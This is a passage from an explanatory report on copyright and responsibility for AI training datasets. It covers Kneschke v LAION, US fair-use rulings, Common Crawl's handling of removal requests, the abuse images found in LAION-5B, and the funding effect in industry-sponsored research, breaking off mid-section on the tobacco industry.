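The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. Its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), describes creating the dataset as a methodical and verifiable process that belongs to applied research. The judges also gave weight to LAION's use of CLIP to filter the pairs, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. This reasoning might not help a nonprofit that only copied files and passed them on.

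### Why Stability AI's support did not defeat the exception

The published judgment omits company names, but Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* identifies Stability AI as the company whose influence Kneschke alleged. He told the court that Stability AI's founder had said in an interview that the company financed the dataset. He also pointed out that a LAION co-founder was Stability AI's head of machine learning operations and that another LAION member was a research scientist there.

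LAION admitted that the company gave it computing power during its founding phase, but said that another body had done so too and that it had received no money from the company. It also said that neither the company nor its legal representatives were members of LAION, and that the company had no preferential access to its results. This is compatible with the founder's account that he financed the dataset, because he could have done so by paying for processors without giving LAION cash.

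The Regional Court said that two members' jobs at a company did not prove that the company controlled LAION's research. Kneschke had not claimed that this company received the dataset before others did. His evidence of early access concerned another payment. In a chat message of 28 September 2021, a LAION co-founder urged colleagues to hurry because an AI company had contributed $5,000. The co-founder wanted the donor to have the data even if LAION could not yet release it publicly.

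The court did not decide whether such a promise of early access would count as preferential access, because nothing suggested that the company behind the $5,000 controlled LAION. That company was apparently not among those that employed LAION's members. Kneschke therefore had some evidence that one company influenced LAION and some evidence that another had early access, but the law requires the same company to have both.

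The appeal court agreed. As Bird & Bird explain, it held that neither providing computing power nor paying $5,000 amounts to structural control over a research agenda. LAION members' jobs at Google or Stability AI would have mattered only if those members had exercised control on their employers' behalf.

The courts applied the statute as written, but the rule is a poor test of how far a nonprofit depends on a company. The claimant has to prove both influence and access, and outsiders seldom see the agreements or private messages that would prove them. It is also irrelevant under the rule whether the project could have gone ahead without the company. The rule covers a simpler kind of laundering, in which a developer controls a research body and gets its datasets first or keeps them to itself. It generally doesn't apply when the data is published to everyone at once, however much one company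 gains from it.

### Why the appeal court also applied the general exception

The research exception was enough to decide the appeal. According to Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2 text and data mining under court scrutiny*, the judges apparently added the general exception to make their ruling less vulnerable to a further appeal. LAION would still win under the general exception if a higher court decided that it was not a research organisation.

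This second ground matters more for Baio's argument than the first because companies can also use the general exception. On the appeal court's reasoning, Stability AI could have downloaded the same preview in 2021, compared it with its caption and relied on the same provision. LAION therefore did not need its nonprofit status for this result, at least for this act of copying.

LAION's nonprofit status may have helped a little in the last stage of the analysis. European law applies a "three-step test" to copyright exceptions. They must be limited to special cases, must not interfere with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. The appeal court found that a dataset made for internal analysis did not compete with Kneschke's sales, and that possible competition from future AI models was too abstract to count. When it weighed his interests,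 the court mentioned LAION's non-commercial purpose, which a company would lack, along with the technical need for the copy and his opportunity to opt out.

### Why the opt-out failed

Since at least January 2021, Bigstock's terms had forbidden visitors to use "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to download or scrape its content, according to Technology's Legal Edge. Both courts accepted that a photographer could rely on a reservation of rights made by his agency, but they disagreed about whether Bigstock's was machine-readable, as section 44b requires for works online.

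The Regional Court was inclined to think that terms written in ordinary English were good enough. It thought it contradictory to let developers use the exception to build ever better language models without requiring them to use such models to read an owner's terms. It also suspected that LAION already had suitable technology in 2021, because its software could compare captions with pictures. The court did not rule on the point because it had already decided the case under the research exception.

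The appeal court did rule on it, and disagreed. The judges said, in a passage quoted in heise online's *AI Training*, that a program that can match a caption to a picture cannot necessarily evaluate long terms of use. That seems right, since scoring a short caption is much easier. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that Bigstock's clause also never mentioned text and data mining, so a program would have had to work out that the general ban on bots covered it.

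Kneschke had to show that software could have read the clause in 2021, but the tools he pointed to, such as ChatGPT, were not widely available then. He also argued that somebody could easily have programmed a suitable tool, but he raised this too late for the court to consider. The judges left open whether a data collector might have a duty to write such a tool.

The outcome depends heavily on when the data was downloaded. The appeal court allowed for technical progress, so the same sentence might be a valid opt-out for a download made in 2026, when language models can easily read terms of use. Courts elsewhere have not settled the question either. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* contrasts an Amsterdam court, which required a reservation that automated systems could detect and process in practice, with a Danish court that thought a ban in a public web page's data policy could be enough.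 As valid opt-outs become more common, research status becomes more valuable, because research organisations may ignore opt-outs that companies must respect.

### The case before the Federal Court of Justice

Kneschke appealed again, and the Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy and said the case concerned only the dataset, not its later use. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means evaluating large quantities of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of data mining because it produced information about whether picture and text matched.

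The court said it might have to refer questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice, which could delay a final judgment for a long time. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the court's decision. Until then the appeal judgment is not final. If the Federal Court accepted the research exception but rejected the general one, nonprofit research status would decide whether the defence applied, and a company that had copied the same photograph in the same way would have no comparable defence.

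### What the developer still has to answer for

Lawyers disagree about whether the Hamburg appeal ruling extended the general exception to training generative models. Bird & Bird say it did, while Technology's Legal Edge says the court expressly left that question open. The Federal Court's summary, in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), supports the narrower reading. LAION's caption check already counted as mining, so the appeal court did not need to decide whether later training did.

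In November 2025, a Munich court ruled on a claim over song lyrics that GEMA, a German music rights society, brought against OpenAI. According to the editors' summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the court held that the general exception covers copies made to prepare training material but not the copying that occurs in training the model. It also held OpenAI responsible for infringing outputs, at least when the user typed only a simple prompt. Under this ruling, the developer would be liable for the most commercially important copies, no matter who assembled the dataset. OpenAI's appeal was pending when the summary appeared.

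Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, took a view more favourable to developers in his November 2026 opinion on a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. He considered the questions about training inadmissible but answered them anyway, saying that the general exception usually permits training, as reported by Cornelißen (2026) in *EuGH-Gutachten*. He said the exception doesn't cover training on material from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites. The Court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to. Szpunar and the Munich judges disagree about whether developers have a defence, but neither suggests that a developer can rely on the data collector's defence.

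For that reason Paul Keller of Open Future, a think tank, argued in *LAION vs Kneschke* (2024) that Kneschke had sued the wrong party, and recommended suing Stability AI or another company that had trained on the dataset. Keller relied on the Regional Court's view that Bigstock's opt-out was probably valid. The appeal court later rejected that view, so a claim against Stability AI would now be harder to win. But Keller was right that Stability AI's copying was a separate matter. He also observed that Kneschke could not have known about the use of his photograph if LAION had kept its dataset private, so in that respect publication made it easier to hold somebody to account.

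Training a model in another country can protect a developer from liability more than using a nonprofit does. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim over training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. Training abroad may offer less protection in Germany. In July 2026 a Munich court ordered a defendant not to copy certain songs to train a music model, even if the copying took place in the United States (LG München I, 2026).

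### Fair use in the United States

American law has no specific exception for text and data mining, so defendants rely on fair use. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors for courts to weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market. The first factor includes whether the use "is of a commercial nature or is for nonprofit educational purposes". Baio's second premise therefore has some support in the statute.

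Nonprofit purpose is only part of the first factor, however. Courts also ask whether a use is transformative, meaning it has a new purpose or character. In *Warhol v Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court examined the particular use in dispute and accepted that copying the same work might be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. A company that uses a research group's dataset therefore can't rely on the group's purpose. Even a nonprofit can lose, as in *Hachette v Internet Archive* (2024), where a federal appeals court ruled against the Archive although it agreed that the Archive's lending of scanned books was non-commercial.

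The US Copyright Office has considered Baio's scenario. In 2023 it asked the public how fair use should apply when researchers build a dataset non-commercially and somebody later adapts it for commercial use, and whether it matters if AI companies funded the research. In its pre-publication report on generative AI training, released in May 2025, the Office looks at whether the particular use is commercial and doesn't treat an organisation's nonprofit status as decisive. It also says that knowingly using a dataset of pirated works should count against fair use but not settle the question. Courts don't have to follow the report, but its approach gives little help to a company that hopes to rely on a nonprofit's motives.

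One protection in US copyright law does depend on the type of organization. Courts can award statutory damages, which require no proof of loss, but they must waive them for nonprofit educational institutions, libraries and archives that reasonably believed their copying was fair use. A nonprofit that collects data may benefit from this rule, but a company that later copies the same material does not.

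#### Bartz v Anthropic

*Bartz v Anthropic* is a more practical test of Baio's prediction. In early 2021, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. The programmer Shawn Presser had compiled it, and EleutherAI had distributed it within the Pile, a large free collection of text for training language models. EleutherAI was then an informal group of volunteers and became a nonprofit only in 2023. Anthropic then downloaded at least seven million more copies of books from two online pirate libraries, and later bought and scanned millions of printed books.

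Three authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use because it was highly transformative. He held that scanning books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. He did not rule on infringing outputs because the plaintiffs had not alleged any.

The fact that researchers had already shared Books3 was no defence for Anthropic. Judge Alsup looked at what Anthropic itself had downloaded and why it had kept the files. He excused the commercial training but condemned the way Anthropic had acquired some of the books, which was the opposite of what critics of AI training might have expected.

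Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books. The settlement covered only books from the two pirate libraries. Alsup had declined to certify a class for Books3 because its files were difficult to match to particular works, so a book that Anthropic had obtained only through Books3 did not qualify for payment. Some authors therefore lost out because others had assembled the dataset with poor records, and this would have happened whether or not a nonprofit was involved.

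Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same district took a different approach to pirated books in *Kadrey v Meta*. He considered Meta's downloads in light of their eventual purpose, training, and ruled for Meta because the authors had produced too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He said that other authors might win with better evidence. If other courts follow Chhabria, a company may have less to fear from a dataset's unlawful origins, but again because of how the company used the data, not because a nonprofit collected it.

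In October 2023, a group of authors including the former governor Mike Huckabee sued EleutherAI, Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg over Books3. They later dropped their claims against EleutherAI but continued against the companies. Claimants who want compensation have a good reason to pursue the party with money, though Baio expected complaints to stop at the collector.

### One photograph, three ways of copying it

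Suppose a photographer puts a free preview of a picture on a public website. A nonprofit research group downloads it to build a dataset and publishes the link. One company finds the picture with its own crawler, and another downloads it using the nonprofit's link. The table shows the legal position of the nonprofit and each company when they copy the picture for a dataset, if the Hamburg appeal ruling stands.

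| Who copies the photograph | EU, no valid opt-out | EU, valid opt-out | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit research group | Lawful under either exception | Lawful under the research exception | Non-commercial purpose favours fair use but doesn't guarantee it |
| Company with its own crawler | Lawful under the general exception | Infringes without a licence | Depends on its purpose, its source and harm to the market |
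| Company using the nonprofit's links | Lawful under the general exception | Infringes without a licence | The same as for the company with its own crawler |

The two companies are in the same legal position because each makes its own download. The company that uses the list must also check for an opt-out when it downloads the picture, even if the nonprofit collected the link years earlier. If it trains on the picture, it needs a defence for that too. It may also be liable for a memorised copy or an infringing output.

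Liability for the search moves to the nonprofit. A company that starts from LAION's finished list never has to copy the roughly 44 billion images that LAION checked and rejected, so only LAION could face a claim over those copies. This benefits the company, but the owners of the rejected images lose little because nobody trains on their work.

The division of liability changes if the nonprofit distributes files instead of links. The company still makes a copy when it downloads them, but the nonprofit also risks liability for sharing protected works with the public. Open Future points out that the European research exception covers copying but not making works available, although a few countries, including Slovenia and Bulgaria, have gone further. LAION avoided this problem by publishing only links.

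A company sheds the most liability when it adopts a model that a university or nonprofit has already trained, the other route Baio described. The company has then copied no photographs for training, and the researchers may be able to rely on the research exception for their copies. A photographer could still sue the company over infringing outputs. On the Munich court's reasoning, she could also object each time the company copied the model if it contained a memorised copy of her picture, but she would first have to show that it did.

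## Who answers for harmful or unwanted material in nonprofit datasets?

Most people who find their work or their child's photograph in a training dataset ask someone to remove it rather than sue. The request is fully effective only if it reaches the nonprofit that collected the material, the company that hosts the files, the developers that downloaded them, and whoever distributes the models trained on them.

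News publishers asked Common Crawl to delete their articles, but it kept its old files. After researchers found links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, LAION withdrew the dataset and cleaned it. In both cases, most copies of the data and most models trained on it were unaffected.

### How paywalled articles entered Common Crawl

*The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers* (Reisner, 2025), a November investigation for The Atlantic, estimated that Common Crawl's archive held millions of news articles, many from publishers that charge for access. Many news sites send the whole article to the reader's browser, along with a script that hides the text from anyone without a subscription. Common Crawl's software, CCBot, saves the page without running the script, so the archive gets the full text.

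In his reply the same day, Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, denied that CCBot goes behind paywalls, logs in to websites or evades access restrictions. Both accounts can be true, because the publisher's server sends the article to any visitor that requests it, so CCBot can collect it without breaking in.

Publishers can stop this by checking subscriptions before they send the text, or by blocking CCBot in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Common Crawl says it obeys these files. In 2026, 41.3% of the sites surveyed for *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, published by the news industry technical standards body IPTC, blocked CCBot, slightly more than blocked ByteDance's crawler. But a block doesn't remove articles that Common Crawl has already saved.

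### What publishers heard about removal

The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in 2023, and the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other copyright owners in Denmark, made the same request for its members' material in 2024. Common Crawl agreed to both requests. About six months after the Danish request, Common Crawl's lawyer wrote that roughly half of the material was gone. Reisner spoke to other publishers who had received similar progress reports.

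He then examined the archive and found articles from the Times and the Danish publishers still in it. None of the files that hold page content appeared to have changed since 2016. Yet Common Crawl's public search tool showed "no captures" for the Times in crawls that contained its articles, so a publisher who used the tool to check a removal would have thought it had worked.

Skrenta called the accusation of lying false. He wrote that Common Crawl responds promptly to requests and has never claimed that removal was instant or complete. He added that a small team looks after many petabytes of data, leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls, and makes them inaccessible through the public tools. He also said that the search tool was built for efficient searching, not to confirm that a page had been deleted.

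That last defence is weak. If Common Crawl responds to a removal request partly by hiding the publisher's pages from its search tool, the publisher will take an empty result as confirmation that the pages were removed. Skrenta also did not explain what the lawyer's figure of one half referred to. Common Crawl may have been counting pages hidden from its index, but a publisher who had asked for deletion is unlikely to have understood it that way.

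Skrenta's technical argument is better. Common Crawl stores pages in WARC files, a format that libraries and archives also use, and he describes these files as immutable. Each file holds thousands of pages in sequence, and a separate index records where each page begins. Removing one page shifts all the later ones, so Common Crawl would have to replace the file and correct the index, then do the same for every other crawl in which the publisher appears. Researchers also have a reason to want old crawls left alone, since they can't repeat an earlier study on data that has changed.

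All this makes deletion expensive but still possible. In its terms of use, Common Crawl reserves the right to remove any content "at any time and for any reason", as publishers later pointed out. Whether it deletes an article therefore depends on how much it will spend and how much damage to the historical record it will accept.

### Publishers' demands and Common Crawl's changes in 2026

In September 2025, Common Crawl launched an Opt-Out Registry that lists every legal request it received. Common Crawl (2025) explained that it launched the registry because many users of its archive did not know about these requests. Developers can use the list to filter out the sites it names.

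The publishers wanted much more, and in April 2026 their trade association, the News/Media Alliance, wrote to Skrenta. It asked Common Crawl to delete articles on request, forbid the use of its archive for AI, and warn users that taking material from a registered site would breach its terms. The Alliance's *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026) reports that some members had been waiting more than two and a half years for removals. The Alliance also complained that the registry only lists who asked to be excluded from crawls, with no instruction to leave their material alone. Twenty publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, used the letter to opt out, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026).

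A second trade body, Digital Content Next, then sent a cease-and-desist letter. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reported in June that the trade body's lawyers said Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed a removal, then said after long delays that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it. The lawyers were considering whether such statements amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

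By then the registry included more than 900 news websites under the Alliance's entry, so Common Crawl had acted on at least that part of the April letter. Skrenta (2026) said in *Q2 2026 Update* that Common Crawl was still refining the registry. It was also helping to write a technical standard that would let website owners state how AI developers may use their pages. Common Crawl kept crawling, and later published an analysis of files from its July 2026 crawl.

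These changes mostly protect future articles. A registry entry has no effect on an article saved in 2019 unless a conscientious developer chooses to skip it.

### What the donations can show about influence

Common Crawl received very little money from AI companies until recently, although critics suspect that such money explains its reluctance. The figures in the table come from Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation* profile, which draws on tax filings, and from Grantable's list of grants to the foundation.

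| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Gift from the Elbaz Family Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $451,447 | $170,140 | $450,000 |
| 2023 | $1,297,813 | $600,149 | $500,000 |
| 2024 | $1,467,641 | $1,326,638 | $500,000 |

The founder's family paid for almost everything at Common Crawl in 2022. In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $250,000, together matching what the family gave. Common Crawl's tax return for 2023, *Form 990-PF*, shows a surplus of $697,664, so it would have covered its costs that year without either company.

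By 2024 Common Crawl had become more dependent on donors other than Elbaz, whose gift covered only 38% of spending. Expenses had more than doubled, partly because it now paid its executive director and chief technology officer a total of about $350,000. By the News/Media Alliance's count, over 60% of that year's donations came from donors tied to generative AI companies or data brokers. More than half of that money came from Anthropic, OpenAI and a foundation linked to Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. The Alliance is a party to the dispute and defined its category broadly, but even a much narrower count would be hard to reconcile with Skrenta's statement that such gifts are a small fraction of operating needs. He may have been including Amazon's free hosting, which could easily be worth more than all the cash donations.

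The sums show that Common Crawl would now struggle to replace its AI donors, but not that the donors changed anything. Common Crawl had offered its data on Amazon's servers since 2011, as Card recounts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on it years before making a gift. If Reisner is right about the files, Common Crawl was also leaving old crawls untouched well before OpenAI or Anthropic gave it anything. The gifts therefore can't explain how these policies began. They might help explain why Common Crawl keeps them despite pressure, since a ban on AI use would offend donors who pay for a large part of its staff. Establishing that would require finding a condition attached to a gift, or a decision that changed after one.

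Common Crawl's lobbying doesn't settle the question either. In its submission to a UK consultation on copyright and AI, Common Crawl argued that whoever trains on the data should apply opt-outs, not the organisation that archives the pages. This would give developers more work, which one wouldn't expect their mouthpiece to propose, but it would also keep the archive complete, which suits developers.

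### Where a publisher's request stops

Amazon hosts the main public copy of Common Crawl's data under its Open Data Sponsorship Program, as IIPC's *Common Crawl Foundation* notes, but both trade bodies wrote to Common Crawl and not to Amazon. If Common Crawl deleted a newspaper's old articles, they would disappear from that copy but remain in C4 and the Pile, which preserve parts of old crawls. The maintainers of those collections would have to delete them too, as would everyone who had downloaded a copy.

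A trained model is harder to correct than its dataset. A developer can block some outputs, such as a chatbot's recital of a long passage. But an article's influence is spread across the model's parameters, and the only dependable way to remove it is to retrain the model without the article. A developer is unlikely to spend millions of dollars on that for one newspaper.

The newspaper may not know which developer to approach. Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* suggested in 2024 that Common Crawl require its users to credit the archive. This would have given publishers a partial list of the models trained on it, with almost no burden on anyone.

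According to the Alliance, Common Crawl's terms require users to cover the archive's losses if their use of the data for AI leads to a legal claim. The Alliance reads this as an invitation to use the archive for AI, but it could equally be ordinary legal caution. Either way, the clause puts the cost on the developer, contrary to what Baio's account of data laundering would suggest, though it gives the publisher nothing.

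### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Copyright owners and archivists can reasonably disagree about whether an old news article should stay in an archive. Nobody defends keeping images of child sexual abuse, so the LAION-5B case shows more clearly what the parties can do when they agree on the aim.

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* in December 2023. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) Possessing such images is a crime in the United States, so Thiel could not download the dataset's pictures and look. He worked from the links and from numerical descriptions of the images:

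1. LAION's software had scored each image for how likely it was to be sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe. Thiel started with images that had very high scores.
2. He submitted their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that turns an image into a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images.
3. He searched the dataset for images whose numerical descriptions closely resembled those of the matches, and used a classifier to look for abuse images that nobody had catalogued.
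4. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to handle such material, checked the results.

Thiel found 3,226 suspected links to abuse images, roughly one in every 1.8 million entries, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. He considered the count too low. Many links no longer worked by 2023, PhotoDNA recognises only images that someone has already reported, and the search would have missed most abuse images to which LAION's software had given a low score.

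Thiel could do this because LAION had published its links and scores, which supports the argument that openness permits inspection. But in 2021 Abeba Birhane, Vinay Uday Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe had already reported in *Multimodal datasets* that LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B, contained pornography and images of rape. Their findings did not stop LAION from releasing the much larger LAION-5B the following year, with warnings and safety scores attached.

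### Withdrawal and the cleaned release

LAION took both datasets offline when Thiel's report appeared. It could do so immediately because it had no paying customers and no product that depended on the datasets. LAION had published only links, so the withdrawal did not remove any images from the web. Thiel had also reported the links to child protection organisations in the United States and Canada, which can ask websites to remove the images.

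In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. It had checked the dataset against lists of links and hashes from Stanford, the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline for reporting abuse images, and removed 2,236 links as a result. These included the 1,008 that experts had confirmed for Thiel, but it is unclear from LAION's announcement how many of his other 2,218 suspected links were removed. LAION urged people who held the old dataset to switch to the new one. They could also compare the two and delete from their old copy any entries missing from the new version.

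This repair went much further than Common Crawl's, partly because LAION only had to remove lines from a list, while Common Crawl would have to rebuild archive files. LAION could also work with hotlines, which have spent decades building lists of abuse images and have staff who may lawfully look at them. No similar body keeps a list of news articles whose owners want them deleted, though the Opt-Out Registry is a first step toward one.

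LAION was less accommodating about ordinary family photographs. In June 2024 Human Rights Watch reported finding 170 pictures of Brazilian children in the dataset, some with names in the caption or link, after checking less than 0.0001% of the images. LAION agreed to remove the links but told Human Rights Watch that children and their guardians were responsible for taking personal photographs off the internet. Skrenta told Reisner much the same about publishers: "You shouldn't have put your content on the internet" if you didn't want it there. A parent who shared a picture with relatives in 2010 could not have known what LAION would do with it in 2021.

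### Models already trained on LAION-5B

Withdrawing the dataset did not change models already trained on it. Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, was trained on a subset of LAION-5B, and people were already using modified versions to make sexual images of children. Thiel recommended that distributors withdraw models based on version 1.5 unless someone had added safeguards. Stability AI responded that it had filtered the data before training and had taken further steps to limit misuse.

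The American company Runway, which had published version 1.5, removed it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024, about eight months after the report. Runway described this as the planned retirement of old research models and did not mention the abuse images. Other users soon re-uploaded a copy to the same site. Anyone who had downloaded the model could also keep running it on a home computer, and Runway, Stability AI and LAION could not stop them.

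It is uncertain how much a retrained model would have helped. Thiel thought a few thousand images probably had some influence, but he didn't claim they were the main reason the model could produce abuse imagery. A model that has learned what children look like and what sexual acts look like can combine the two. Thiel was more worried that repeated copies of the same photograph could lead a model to reproduce a particular victim. To prevent abuse imagery in general, a developer would have to exclude either nearly all explicit material or images of children from the training data, and removing known abuse images from LAION-5B did neither.

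### The duties that no party took up

In Common Crawl's case, no one has taken responsibility for deleting old articles. Common Crawl says that developers should apply opt-outs, but its terms do not require them to check the registry, and publishers have no contract with anyone who downloads the data. No one has to tell a publisher that a model was trained on its articles.

LAION accepted the duty to clean its dataset, but only after the damage was done. If it had compared its links with the hotlines' lists before the 2022 release, it would probably have caught many of the links it removed in 2024. After the release, nobody took responsibility for ensuring that developers deleted the illegal files from their own computers, or for saying which models had trained on them. The victims in the pictures had no practical way to find out.

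The record supports part of Baio's prediction. The complaints went largely to the collectors, and the trained models mostly stayed unchanged. Nonprofit status probably mattered less than he supposed, since Google can't recall every copy of C4 either. But a small nonprofit has less money for repairs, and Common Crawl's spending in 2024 would not have paid for retraining one large model.

Some of these gaps would be easy to close. If LAION had asked people for an email address before they downloaded its dataset, it could have written to them all in December 2023. Some would have given false addresses, and others would have passed on copies, but the larger developers would have found it hard to claim they had never heard about the problem.

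## Does industry money change research findings? Evidence from tobacco, sugar, medicine and air pollution

Studies funded by drug companies are about a quarter more likely than other studies to report that the sponsor's product works. This is an example of the funding effect, the tendency of sponsored studies to reach results or conclusions that suit the sponsor. Researchers can measure the effect in medicine because they can compare thousands of trials with different funders. They can't measure it from the accounts of a single organisation such as Common Crawl, whose tax filings show who gave it money but not what it would have done without those donors.

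Tobacco and sugar companies gained from paying for research through a separate body. But industry money doesn't always change findings. The Health Effects Institute, which gets half its money from vehicle makers, upheld findings on air pollution that industry had attacked.

### Measuring the funding effect

The best measurement comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers, each of which groups a set of drug or device studies by who paid for them and compares the results, for example by counting how many favoured the product. Together the papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, which also explains that medicine suits this method because most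 trial reports declare their funding and trials in the same area are often similar enough to pool.

Researchers usually compare industry-sponsored studies with other studies using a risk ratio, which is the share of sponsored studies with a given outcome divided by the share of other studies with it. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, which covered animal studies of these cholesterol-lowering drugs, counted favourable conclusions in 18 of 19 studies with industry sponsorship (94.7%) and 21 of 28 without it (75%). The risk ratio was 1.26, meaning the sponsored studies were 26% more likely to favour the drug. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of ratios that fit the data, ran from 0.99 to 1.60. It just includes 1, which would mean no difference, so chance could explain the gap in a sample this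 small.

Cochrane's ratios are similar, but some rest on far more studies and so have narrower intervals.

| What the papers compared | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Agreement between a study's results and its conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
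| Low risk of bias from poor blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies did. Most of the sponsored studies would therefore have reached the same result whoever paid for them, but a reader can't tell which 14 or so would have come out differently.

Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The confidence interval for harms is so wide that sponsored studies might report favourable results a third less often than other studies or nearly three times as often. TranspariMED (2017), which covers transparency in medical research, summarised the review as showing that company studies find fewer harms, but four papers are too few to show that. Lundh's team also couldn't estimate how much larger the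 benefits looked in sponsored studies, because the 19 relevant papers reported their data too differently to combine.

Someone who applied the usual quality checks would have rated the industry-sponsored studies at least as highly as the others. Reviewers normally ask whether a trial assigned patients at random, hid the assignments from the people enrolling them, kept track of everyone and reported all its planned outcomes. Cochrane found no difference between industry's studies and the rest on these points. Industry's studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment.

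Cochrane concludes that sponsorship produces a bias that the standard checks cannot explain. Some of the better results could also arise because companies drop weak products early and pay for large trials only of those likely to succeed. But this doesn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often, since there is no need to exaggerate the results of a good product.

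*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding (92%), compared with 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). Trials that made their full protocol (the plan of the study) available favoured the sponsor about as often as those that didn't. These percentages are likely to be higher than in trials generally, because the study covered only the most cited trials and doctors probably cite successes more than failures.

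### How a careful study can still favour its sponsor

Sponsors can influence a trial's result through the choice of comparator, the treatment against which researchers test a new one. A company with a new painkiller can test it against a dummy pill instead of the best existing drug, or against a rival drug at too low a dose. The trial may be randomized, blinded and free of arithmetical errors, and still not show whether a doctor should switch to the new drug. Quality checks mostly concern how researchers ran the comparison, and much less whether it was worth making. According to TranspariMED, Lundh's team listed the framing of questions among the common ways sponsors influence outcomes. The team also said that journals often fail to enforce their own rules on disclosing what the sponsor did.

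A sponsor can also choose which results to make public. If a company pays for several studies and publishes only the encouraging ones, the published studies are misleading as a group even if each is accurate. *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio, 2018) reports that the Sugar Research Foundation, a US trade body, did something similar in the 1970s. The foundation stopped funding a project and did not disclose the preliminary data. Those data strengthened the case that sugar raises triglycerides, fats in the blood that later research linked to heart disease.

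Finally, researchers have a good deal of freedom in how they describe what they found. The gap between results and conclusions in Cochrane's table measures this directly. Tobacco in Australia cites an extreme example, a review of tobacco papers in a toxicology journal. Of the papers by industry-affiliated authors, 76% drew conclusions that served the industry and none drew unfavourable ones. The BMJ, PLOS Medicine and several other journals no longer publish research funded by the tobacco industry.

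Industry-sponsored studies don't always report larger benefits. In the animal studies of statins, industry-sponsored experiments drew more favourable conclusions than other experiments but estimated smaller benefits from the drugs. A plausible reason is that what a funder wants from a study depends on how it plans to use the result. A company uses animal studies to decide whether to pay for human trials, and it loses a lot of money if a useless drug looks promising.

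### The Council for Tobacco Research

By the early 1950s, medical researchers had published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1954 the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies responded by founding the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, persuaded the executives to support science rather than shun it. By funding research, they could amplify the scientists who still doubted the link.

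The Council's Scientific Advisory Board screened ordinary grant applications and made the Council look like a normal scientific funder. But the Council also paid for "special projects" that never went to the board. SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects*, a wiki page in a series funded by an anti-smoking foundation, reproduces a federal court's findings about them. The companies' chief lawyers and outside law firms directed the projects, mainly to find and prepare friendly witnesses for Congress, regulators and the courts. The companies could see scientists' papers before journals did and had some say in what was published. Between 1966 and October 1990, they paid about $18.3 million into the special projects fund, nearly two thirds of it from Reynolds and Philip Morris.

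In January 1966 one of the lawyers wrote to the president of Lorillard, another cigarette maker, that the industry's research fell into three categories: "adversary needs", such as dealing with Congress and litigation, "defensive needs", and basic research.

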